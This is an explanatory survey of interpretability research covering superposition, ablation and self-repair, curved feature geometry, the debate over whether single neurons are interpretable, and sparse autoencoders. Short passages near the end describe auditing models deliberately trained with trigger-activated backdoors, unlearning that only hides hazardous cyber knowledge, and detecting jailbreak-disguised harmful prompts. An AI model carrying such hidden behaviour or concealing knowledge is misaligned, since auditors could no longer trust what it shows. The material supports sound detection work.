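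Activations can mislead researchers in a similar way. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already makes all the pairwise ANDs readable. A researcher who finds "in French and about food" in a layer's activations may therefore have found something that no later layer uses.

### Parts that cover for one another

Even when a network's parts are known, testing them separately can give the wrong answer. Suppose two units with activations *a* and *b* determine an output of min(1, *a* + *b*), which a network can compute with one neuron and a constant as 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*). If *a* and *b* are both 1, the output is 1. Setting either unit to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. The gradient for each unit is also zero, because the output is flat around that point. Single-unit ablation and gradient-based attribution would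 therefore assign no importance to either unit, even though the output depends only on these two.

An AND, ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), produces the opposite error. When both units are 1, removing either one takes the output from 1 to 0, so the separate effects add up to 2, even though removing both lowers the output by only 1.

Zhang and Wang's Taylor-series correction cannot help with min(1, *a* + *b*) when *a* and *b* are both 1, because every higher derivative there is also zero. Averaging the gradient while both activations shrink together from 1 to 0 works, giving each unit half the credit. But this requires knowing which units to shrink together, and 20 units have about a million possible subsets.

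*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) analyses circuits in terms of gates such as min(1, *a* + *b*), where either unit can produce the whole output alone. A circuit that contains only one of the two units therefore passes the usual test of sufficiency. An experimenter can detect the omission only by removing the circuit and finding that the behaviour survives.

Language models with billions of weights contain redundant parts, including the six neurons that favour a vowel after "an", as well as later components that respond when an earlier one is removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers from language models and found that another attention layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages redundancy. They also found that late MLP layers tend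 to lower the score of the most likely token, counteracting what earlier layers have added.

When a later component cancels part of an attention head's output, removing the head can make it look as though a backup has compensated for the loss. Suppose the head adds 2 to the logit of "Paris", and a late MLP subtracts 40% of whatever the head has added. Their net contribution is 1.2, so removing the head lowers the logit by only 1.2, because the MLP then has nothing to subtract. Someone who had measured the head's direct contribution as 2 would conclude that another component had compensated for the other 0.8, even though no backup had switched on.

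*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual attention heads on general training text, rather than on a few chosen prompts. It occurred across many later layers of several models, but it was imperfect and noisy, and the amount varied from head to head. Part of it came from a small set of MLP neurons that partly erase the outputs of earlier components, much like the MLP in the example.

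*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that removing a head completely cannot distinguish a backup that switches on from a component that responds in proportion to its input, because it gives only one measurement. Reducing the head's output in steps could distinguish them. If the output were halved, the logit would fall by 0.6 with the proportional MLP above, whereas a backup might do nothing until the head's output dropped below some level.

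Because the amount of compensation varies so much, experimenters cannot apply one standard correction to every ablation, and a small effect is weak evidence of how much the removed component normally contributes.

### Circles, curves and directions that are always on

In the toy model, each feature is either present or absent and has one direction. Language models represent some concepts differently. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, arrange the days of the week in a circle and use the circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

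If day *j* lies at the point (cos 2π*j*/7, sin 2π*j*/7), moving forward two days is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn, and Sunday is next to Monday without any special rule. Projecting the circle onto a single direction loses information. For example, projecting onto the direction of Monday gives 1 for Monday but 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so the projection can't distinguish those two days. Seven separate features, one for each day, would identify the day but leave out the circular arrangement that allows a rotation to add days.

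The most detailed case is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not letters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit. If lines are 80 characters wide and the current one has 74, the model has to start a new line before an eight-letter word.

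"When Models Manipulate Manifolds: The Geometry of a Counting Task" found that a language model adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the running count as a position on a manifold, a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface. Here the manifold is a curve that bends through a few dimensions of the residual stream. Each sparse feature in a learned dictionary is active over one stretch of the curve, and neighboring stretches overlap, much as place cells in an animal's brain fire at particular locations. Interventions on these representations confirmed that the model relies on them, and certain character sequences could make it miscount.

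Representing counts along a curve rather than a straight line helps a network that computes with dot products and thresholds. On a line, a neuron with one threshold could pick out all the counts above 40 or all those below it, but not just those between 40 and 45. A single threshold can isolate a short range like this if the counts lie along a suitably curved path.

The features and the curve both describe the model correctly, but the curve is much more useful for explaining it. A list of features with ranges such as "35 to 45 characters" doesn't show that they are parts of one quantity, or that a later step shifts them all together. Gurnee and colleagues had to notice that the features were related and study the curve directly. With a quantity less familiar than line length, a researcher might never recognise that the features belong together.

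Directions that are active on most tokens are another exception. The case for superposition depends on sparsity. In the three-feature example, packing stopped being worthwhile once features were active about half the time. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that some real features may not be sparse, and evidence from language models supports this. The 17 always-on neurons that Shilov and colleagues set aside are one example. Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders keep learning some directions that are active on a large share of tokens, even though training penalises this. Several had recognisable functions, such as tracking position in the text or adjusting the confidence of the model's prediction. When the researchers removed the space these directions occupied and trained a new autoencoder, far fewer dense directions emerged, which suggests that the directions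 come from the model rather than from the way the autoencoder is trained.

Researchers usually describe a feature by collecting the texts that activate it and looking for what they have in common. If a direction is active on nearly all text, that collection is close to a random sample. The direction's meaning lies in its exact value on each token, which is harder to put into words. An explanation also has to account for the direction on nearly every input, even when few other features are active.

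### Why attention is hard to make linear

An MLP neuron's gate takes a weighted sum of the features in one vector. Attention compares two vectors, so activations multiply other activations. For the token at position *i*, a head gives each position *j*, up to and including *i*, a score and then a weight:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}},\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l\le i}e^{s_{il}}}.$$

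Here $d_h$ is the dimension of the head. The query vector $W_Qx_i$ represents the kind of information to retrieve for position *i*, and the key vector $W_Kx_j$ represents the kind of information available at position *j*.

If each of the two residual vectors is a sum of 100 active features, the score is a sum of 10,000 terms, one for every pairing of a feature in the query with a feature in the key. The softmax then makes the positions compete, so the weight on one token also depends on the scores of all the others. (SwiGLU has a milder version of the problem, since it multiplies the gate value by the up value, but both come from the same token's vector.)

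The earlier prompt, "The capital of France is", can be treated as five tokens. Suppose the vector at "is" contains a feature *q* that directs attention to countries, and the vector at "France" contains a feature *k* that marks a country. The score for "France" is 4*qk*, and the other four tokens score 0. When *q* and *k* are both 1, "France" gets a weight of $e^4/(e^4+4)$, or 93%. Removing either feature, or both, reduces the score to 0 and the weight to an equal share of 20%. Each feature therefore seems responsible for the whole drop of 73 percentage points, as in the AND example.

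Attribution is also wrong here. The softmax is nearly flat when the attention weight is close to 93%, and the gradient gives an estimate that removing *q* would lower the weight by 25 points, about a third of the true drop. The softmax is even flatter when a head puts more of its weight on one token, so the queries and keys that produce its strongest attention can receive the lowest attributions. In 2024, János Kramár and colleagues addressed this with AtP-star, a version of gradient attribution that computes the exact attention weights after a query or key changes, instead of relying on the gradient through the softmax.

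A common simplification is to record the attention weights on a given prompt and treat them as constants. Each attention head then becomes a linear map from earlier tokens to the current one, and its output is a sum of contributions from those tokens. This explains what the head moved from "France" to "is", but not why it attended to "France" rather than "capital". In many behaviours, computing the attention weights is the difficult part.

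In the line-breaking study, attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku compare the current character count with the width of the line. Gurnee and colleagues describe the heads as twisting one curve relative to the other. In a simplified version where both curves are circles, if the count lies at angle α, the width at angle β, and the head rotates the count by φ, the dot product of the two unit vectors is cos(α + φ − β). For a given rotation, this depends only on the difference between α and β, and it is largest when the count falls short of the width by a particular amount. Neither vector contains the distance to the end of the line, so the head has to multiply them to obtain it.

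Every transformer with standard attention multiplies queries by keys, so this obstacle is also present in large models. It is still unclear how many of the possible pairings matter on a given input. If only three or four of the 10,000 pairings account for most of a score, a person can read them, but the score could also be the sum of thousands of small terms that no short list would capture.

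## Can individual neurons be understood after all?

Most of a model's weights are in its MLPs, which would be much easier to explain if each neuron had a function that a person could describe. Early researchers hoped for this but kept finding polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things, so from about 2023 many of them turned to studying features learned by a second network. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped produce the field's early evidence, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread that evidence and abandoned neurons too soon.

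### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The most famous polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found the original example of superposition in the same network. In one circuit, a feature for cars seemed to spread into a group of neurons for dogs, and they concluded that the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons for later layers to recover.

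Language models seemed to have the same problem. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that track any of more than 100 properties of text, in seven models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Many neurons in the early layers responded to many unrelated word sequences, and only a combination of them seemed to represent a phrase such as "social security". But some neurons in the middle layers seemed to respond to a single property, such as whether the text is Python code, although no available method could prove that they responded to nothing else.

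Attempts to explain neurons one by one had little success. Anthropic researchers wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread in October 2023 that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". According to Cammarata, the median neuron in the small model they studied scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. That same year, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Such low scores are hard to interpret, because a neuron can score low either because it has no describable function or because the method didn't find it.

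### Another look at the cat and the car

Cammarata thinks the methods were mostly to blame. Researchers often studied a neuron in an image model by having a computer adjust a picture step by step until it activated the neuron as strongly as possible. The process can add anything that raises the activation. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press account of the essay, explains that the training photographs included so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in the adjusted pictures.

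Cammarata's team kept the process closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron, and also looked for the images that suppress it most. The cat-and-car neuron turned out to detect a V shape. Foxes' faces, jets of flame and the fronts of cars activate it, while balls and wheels suppress it.

The car circuit has a similar explanation. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and have matching left and right sides, which describes both dogs and cars seen from the front. Cammarata also found that nothing in the later layers decodes the combination of dog neurons as a car, so the combination can't be storing a hidden car feature. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

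The last layer of InceptionV1 is a bigger test, because researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons there. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, using the same data and number of weights, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

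In another experiment, 高 reduced a layer that detects curves from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. He reports that one of the ten neurons replaced ten separate curve detectors, and two others responded to round shapes. If networks pack unrelated features together when they have too few neurons, the ten neurons should have responded to mixtures of unrelated features instead.

This experiment is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, networks packed only features that were usually absent. Curves appear in almost every photograph, so the theory doesn't clearly predict packing in this layer. A language model handles a huge number of rare names, idioms and facts, which are much better candidates for packing.

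Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that even language models pack features only in the residual stream. One reason is that packing features everywhere would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Another is that the stream needs compression more, because it has to carry the output of every layer. This is more a prediction than a finding, and it's hard to reconcile with what Gurnee and colleagues saw in early layers. However, they judged neurons mainly by the text that activates them, which can make a neuron look less interpretable than it is.

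### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron acquires new uses related to its existing ones, and these lead to further uses. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

If each of a neuron's uses grew out of another, a researcher trying to explain the network can follow the connections between them. Under superposition, unrelated features share a neuron merely because they don't interfere, so a researcher who knows some of its uses can infer almost nothing about the others.

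But almost any two things can be connected in enough small steps, so a plausible chain is weak evidence. A better test would be to predict a neuron's next use before training continues, or to see whether people find it harder to connect uses taken from different neurons than uses of the same one. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, followed the least legible neurons he could find, and reports that they spread to reasonable, neighbouring uses. That is better evidence than a chain constructed afterwards, though it still depends on his judgement of what counts as neighbouring.

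### Where the 90% comes from

Each neuron has two poles, one for each sign of its activation. In the essay's most quoted estimate, from preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3.

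Counting poles makes the result look somewhat cleaner than counting neurons would. A neuron that marks one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles are clean and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both are clean in only 81% of neurons. The remainder is also large in absolute terms, since a model the size of Llama 3 8B has about 918,000 poles, and 2% to 4% of them would be 18,000 to 37,000.

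The estimate also depends on how weak an activation researchers include. Cammarata describes a neuron that activates strongly on the *Titanic* and weakly on sea voyages in general or steam engines. Suppose its highest activation is 10 and, in a million tokens of text, only 200 tokens give an activation above 5. A researcher who looks at everything above half the maximum reads those 200 tokens and finds one subject. If the cutoff is the 97th percentile instead, the researcher reads 30,000 tokens, nearly all with weak activations, and may find several subjects.

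Tools can also make a neuron seem to have more functions than it has. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated uses because it often detects that "boat" is the next word, and the tool considered only the preceding text. Someone also has to decide whether similar idioms in two languages are one thing or two. Cammarata examined small samples more closely and found that, considering only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures. He regards the 90% figure as a rough guide and says he included it because early readers wanted a number. inneratom-ai has promised a labelling study to test that figure, but the group's published results concern how many neurons a model needs.

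### Grouping a neuron's uses by what they do

Cammarata is also an author of the more technical paper by Tigges and colleagues, so it isn't an independent check. But it replaces some of the judgement about what is "related" with measurement. When a neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is active, the researchers trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons use its output. They then cluster these small circuits, and each cluster is a mode of the neuron. Two passages on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in both.

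Most neurons have only one mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect on the model. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Others have a few modes of comparable importance, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Like any clustering, their method still needs a threshold for how similar two circuits must be to be grouped together, but it applies that threshold to the model's connections rather than to an English description of a topic.

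AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. In one of several tests of these descriptions, a judge model given only a neuron's description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage activated that neuron or was random text.

Random text makes this test fairly easy. The judge may recognise passages that activate the Colorado neuron just by noticing the word "Colorado". Passages about Utah or skiing would test whether the description is precise. The accuracy is also a poor guide to how well the judge could use the description to flag rare activations. Suppose the judge is wrong 5% of the time in each direction and the neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000. The judge would then flag about 50 passages by mistake for every one it flagged correctly.

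A harder test was to replace the neuron's activations with the judge's predictions. The judge predicted the activation on each token from the description, and these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. This figure applies only where the neuron is strongly active. If ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and 0.008 of that was repairable, the predictions would recover about 0.006. This is impressive for a description of a sentence or two, but the test replaced one neuron at a time while the rest of the model ran normally. If descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once, their errors could add up or compound through later layers.

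The descriptions were also good enough for writing new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. This is good evidence that a description identifies something the neuron responds to, but not that the neuron responds to nothing else. A passage about Colorado could strongly activate a neuron that responds to both Colorado and tornadoes without revealing its response to tornadoes.

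### Looking at what a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, studied what a neuron outputs instead of what activates it. Their "John" neuron shows why this can matter. It promotes the name "John" for both a Gospel writer and a password cracker, but an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. The neuron responds to both religion and computer security, but it adds the same thing to the residual stream in both cases.

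Researchers translated neurons' output vectors into words with a tool called the J-lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron that adds one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative never adds both at once.

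Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Earlier work had suggested that representations change from layer to layer, which would require a new dictionary for every layer.

Each fact is still spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to it. A researcher may therefore be able to trace how the model recalls that Paris is the capital of France without finding any one neuron that stores the fact. Editing the fact would be harder, because a neuron for France presumably contributes to many other facts too.

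A vector's effect may change with its size. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steered a model toward four different tasks when added at four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steered the model toward its own task, but toward an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt optimised these vectors to have these effects, and the output vectors of ordinary neurons may be much more predictable. Still, an MLP's output is a sum of thousands of neurons' output vectors at varying strengths, so labels for the individual vectors might not explain the sum.

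### Are the neurons useful?

A practical test is whether the labels are useful for a task that doesn't depend on agreeing about what a concept is. Shone and Dunlap tried this on several safety tasks in open models. A Claude agent or a simple search chose neurons from their descriptions, the texts that activate them and the words they promote, so nobody had to collect labelled examples.

The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. So neurons may be most useful for new kinds of harm, for which nobody has labelled examples yet.

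Neurons have a clearer advantage when a developer has fine-tuned a model, because auditors can compare each neuron with the same neuron in the original. Fine-tuning tends to reuse the functions that neurons already had. Shone and Dunlap applied this comparison to models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, for example with a backdoor that makes the model misbehave only in response to a trigger. The changed neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour from the weights.

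They also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining the neurons helps show how. A test of the model's answers could easily miss this, because a model that is suppressing knowledge may give the same wrong answer as one that has forgotten it.

### What the strong activations leave out

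Nearly all the favourable results describe neurons when they are strongly active. Tigges and colleagues count a neuron as strongly active on only about 6% of the tokens it processes.

A layer may contain two tiers of features. Prominent features might each have their own neuron and dominate whenever they are present, while the others are spread over many weak activations and matter mainly when no prominent feature is active. The strong activations would then look clean even though the layer also used superposition. Loss rose only slightly when Tigges and colleagues removed weak activations, which suggests that the second tier, if it exists, contributes little on ordinary text. It could still matter for rare skills or unusual behaviour.

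The choice of text affects the descriptions as well as the loss. An agent that has seen a neuron respond only to news articles about Colorado can't know how it responds to a system prompt, or to a "glitch token", one of the rare tokens that make models behave oddly. testingthewaters proposes the stricter standard that an explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Most labels would be unlikely to meet it. If a prompt asks about Denver, anyone could guess that a Colorado neuron is active and what the answer is likely to be about, without looking inside the model.

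### From names to explanations

Other researchers' reactions to Cammarata's essay ranged from excitement to irritation. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model.

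Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because the first is about explaining a model and the second is about naming its parts. Suppose three neurons have perfect labels: "request for instructions", "dangerous chemicals" and "fiction". When a user asks for a story about a poisoner, all three are active. We can't tell from the labels alone whether the model will refuse, because that depends on how later layers combine the three signals, and perhaps on attention heads, which have no neurons of this kind.

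Good labels would still save a great deal of work, because researchers could study the model directly without first training a second network that only approximates it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be about as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features. As of late 2026, the evidence makes it reasonable to try neurons first, at least for questions about what an MLP contributes. How useful this approach is depends on how much of a model's behaviour comes from combinations of neurons that no single label describes, which Cammarata himself considers an open question.

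## How much do sparse autoencoders recover?

Many researchers who gave up on interpreting individual neurons turned to sparse autoencoders. If a model stores its features in superposition, an autoencoder might separate them by learning a large dictionary of directions, without anyone specifying the features beforehand. The method does find directions that match concepts people recognise, even in very large models. It is harder to establish how much of the model those directions cover and whether the model uses them.

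### Encoding and decoding

The first step is to run the model on a large body of text and save its activation vectors at one place, often the residual stream after a middle layer. The autoencoder then learns two matrices. The encoder turns each saved vector *x* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, and the decoder tries to rebuild the vector from the list:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b.$$

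Each entry of *z* is a latent, and the matching column of the decoder matrix is its direction. (Many papers call latents "features", but a latent need not match anything the model represents.) Gradient descent adjusts both matrices to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the latents' activations, which drives most of them to exactly zero on any one token.

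Suppose the activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has four latents, with directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). An encoder that uses the same directions and no biases turns *x* = (3, 1) into (3, 0, 1, 0), and the decoder rebuilds *x* exactly from the two active latents. With λ = 2, the loss is 0 + 2 × 4 = 8. It falls to 2 + 2 × 2 = 6 if the third latent is off and the first drops from 3 to 2. The penalty has removed a weak latent, as intended, but it has also shrunk the strong one, which adds reconstruction error without reducing the number of active latents.

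In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues avoided the shrinkage by replacing the penalty with TopK, which keeps only the *k* highest latents. In the example, *k* = 1 leaves the first latent at 3 and gives a squared error of 1 instead of 2.

A smaller *k* leaves fewer active latents to read but gives a larger reconstruction error. Reducing both *k* and the error isn't always progress, because a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible activation vector would have no error at *k* = 1 and still explain nothing.

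### Labelling a latent and steering with it

Researchers label latents much as they label neurons, by having a language model describe the texts that activate them and then testing the description on new text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures, although they trained the autoencoder only on text. Another latent responds to misspelled variables, division by zero and other bugs in code, but not to the same misspelling in English prose.

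These labels fit strong activations best. For example, the bridge latent also responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring whether a latent is active on *every* text that fits its label, and this turned out to be a serious weakness.

Steering tests whether a latent affects the model as its label predicts. The experimenter changes latent *i* from its current value to a chosen value *c*:

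$$x'=x+(c-z_i)\,d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's direction. When Templeton and colleagues set the bridge latent to ten times its highest observed value, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Raising the bug latent made the model invent an error message for correct code. Setting it to a large negative value made the model ignore a real bug and give the output that the corrected program would have produced.

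This is much better evidence than a list of matching texts, though values that far outside the normal range show what a direction can do rather than what it usually does. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reproduced basic labelling and steering with public dictionaries for Llama 3.1, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, strength and context. Steering can also have side effects. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, amplifying latents linked to refusal made a model harder to trick into harmful answers but lowered its scores on several general benchmarks.

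### From one layer to GPT-4

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent. The neuron most correlated with this latent responded to a mixture of languages.

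Within a year, Anthropic and OpenAI had applied the method to commercial models.

| Model | Latents | Latents never active in a large sample | Quality of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer (2023) | 4,096 | – | Recovers 79% of the MLP's contribution to the loss |
| One-layer transformer (2023) | 131,072 | – | Recovers 94.5% of the MLP's contribution to the loss |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | 34 million | 65% | Explains at least 65% of the variance |
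| GPT-4 (2024) | 16 million | 7% | Gives the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute |

The third column counts dead latents, which never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. Without them, the Claude dictionary had only about 12 million working latents. Gao and colleagues had far fewer dead latents because they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains inactive latents on the remaining error. Their dictionary had about 15 million working latents, more than the Claude dictionary, which was nominally twice as large.

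Even these dictionaries were probably far from complete. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries. Ronge and colleagues report that the Anthropic team thought 34 million latents were orders of magnitude too few. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need more latents to reach the same error. The main critical tests of 2025 used smaller public dictionaries for open models, some with about 16,000 latents and others with up to a million.

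### The error that remains

The dictionary behind the 10% figure for GPT-4 scored much higher on another measure. Its reconstruction recovered 98.2% of the loss, on a scale where 0% means setting the whole residual vector to zero and 100% means leaving it intact. The two figures can both be right because zeroing the vector raises the loss so much that 1.8% of the increase can still be large. If zeroing raised the loss from 2 to 12, recovering 98.2% would leave it at 2.18. Late in training, a gap of that size can represent a great deal of compute, and here the reconstruction replaced activations at only one layer.

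More latents don't seem to remove all of the error. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their results for GPT-4, with *n* latents of which *k* are active. It measures error as a share of what one would get by always predicting the average activation:

$$E(n,k)=e^{-0.50+0.26\ln k-0.017\ln n-0.042\ln k\,\ln n}+e^{-1.32-0.085\ln k}.$$

The second term doesn't depend on *n*, and with 128 active latents it comes to about 18%. The first term adds about 5% for a dictionary of 16 million latents, for a total of 23%. Doubling the dictionary would lower the total only to about 22%, and by this formula no dictionary could get below 18% without using more latents per token.

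Gao and colleagues found that the curve fitted substantially better with a fixed error term than without one, though it may not hold far beyond the data. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise. The difference matters because an explanation can safely leave out noise, but not a computation that the dictionary cannot represent.

A low error wouldn't prove that the latents are right. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they could check which features the autoencoders recovered. Three of the four leading autoencoder designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Real activations may be easier or harder to separate.

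### Splitting and absorption

The units also change with the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, which responded mainly to letters, to digits, and to base64 that encodes ordinary text. One with 16,384 latents had many more. The researchers called this feature splitting.

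Splitting can be useful. The third base64 latent revealed a distinction that the researchers had not thought of, and Bricken and colleagues suggest that a small dictionary may summarize a larger one. If so, dictionaries of different sizes could all be accurate, and the choice of size would matter less. Splitting also means that nobody can count a model's features by counting latents.

Absorption is more troublesome because it makes a label wrong in places that are hard to predict. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "elephant" along two perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are active whenever a text mentions an elephant. A dictionary with one latent for each direction needs both latents to reconstruct the resulting vector, with a total activation of 2. If the "elephant" latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the vector by itself with an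 activation of √2, or about 1.41. Training for sparsity therefore favours this second dictionary, in which the "animal" latent is active for dogs and horses but not for elephants.

The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so reconstruction error doesn't reveal the problem. Someone who used the "animal" latent as a detector would miss the elephants. Relying on a "deception" latent that similarly missed one kind of lie could be dangerous.

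One fix for absorption is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which has to reconstruct activations from a small part of its dictionary as well as from the whole. If the small part contains "animal" but not "elephant", the "animal" latent has to be active on elephants too. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who are generally pessimistic about autoencoders, wrote in 2025 that this fairly small change seemed to have made substantial progress on absorption.

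### Different seeds and random networks

If a dictionary lists a model's own features, training it again from different random starting weights should give roughly the same list. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two dictionaries with about 131,000 latents each, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, shared only about 30% of their latents. Some latents are much more reproducible. Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers and fitted a dictionary to each. Both dictionaries had an Arabic-script latent, and the activations of these two latents had a correlation of 0.91.

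The 30% figure fits two explanations. The one more favorable to sparse autoencoders is that a model has far more features than a dictionary has room for, and each training run finds a different selection. Any single dictionary would then be an incomplete sample, but its latents could still be real. The other explanation is that the same activations can be divided in many ways that are about equally good, and none of them is the division the model itself uses.

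In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and, as a harsher check, on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder. It then read passages with certain words marked and used the label to judge whether those were the words on which the latent was active.

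In many settings, autoencoder latents from random networks got about the same label scores as those from trained ones. A control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared scored close to chance. Random networks have learned nothing about language, so a high average label score is not evidence that an autoencoder has found learned features.

But the latents in the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, at every depth, while those in the trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. A random network probably keeps much of the structure already present in text, where any given word is rare. A latent that responds to a single word, such as "span", is very easy to label. Bricken and colleagues had earlier shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and found that many of the resulting latents responded to single tokens. They couldn't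 make much sense of the rest.

Steering and ablation are better tests here because they measure how changing a latent affects later layers. The autoencoder is trained without information about those effects, so it wasn't trained to make them match the latent's label.

Average scores can also mislead because they give every latent equal weight. Suppose 990 latents have clear labels and are each active on 0.1% of tokens, while ten have no clear meaning and are each active on half of all tokens. By simple count, 99% of the dictionary is interpretable, but about five of the six latents active on a typical token have no clear meaning. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each latent by how often it is active. They also changed the sparsity penalty to discourage very frequent latents, which removed most of them with only a small increase in error. Some of those latents may have represented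 something real, so the change could make a dictionary less accurate while making it easier to interpret.

### Do latents beat a simple probe?

In 2025, two groups tested whether autoencoders helped with a task that was useful in its own right, comparing latents with linear probes. A linear probe is a classifier that computes $w\cdot x+v$ from an activation vector $x$, with the weights $w$ and the constant $v$ learned from labelled examples. Both groups scored classifiers by AUC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

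Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other collections, which were disguised with new jailbreaks (tricks to make a model break its rules). They expected a classifier that used only a few latents to do better on the new prompts, because it would have fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns.

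The linear probe instead generalized better than the latents. It scored 1.0 on prompts like those in training and more than 0.999 on the new ones. The best single latent couldn't fit the training set. About 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed about half the gap.

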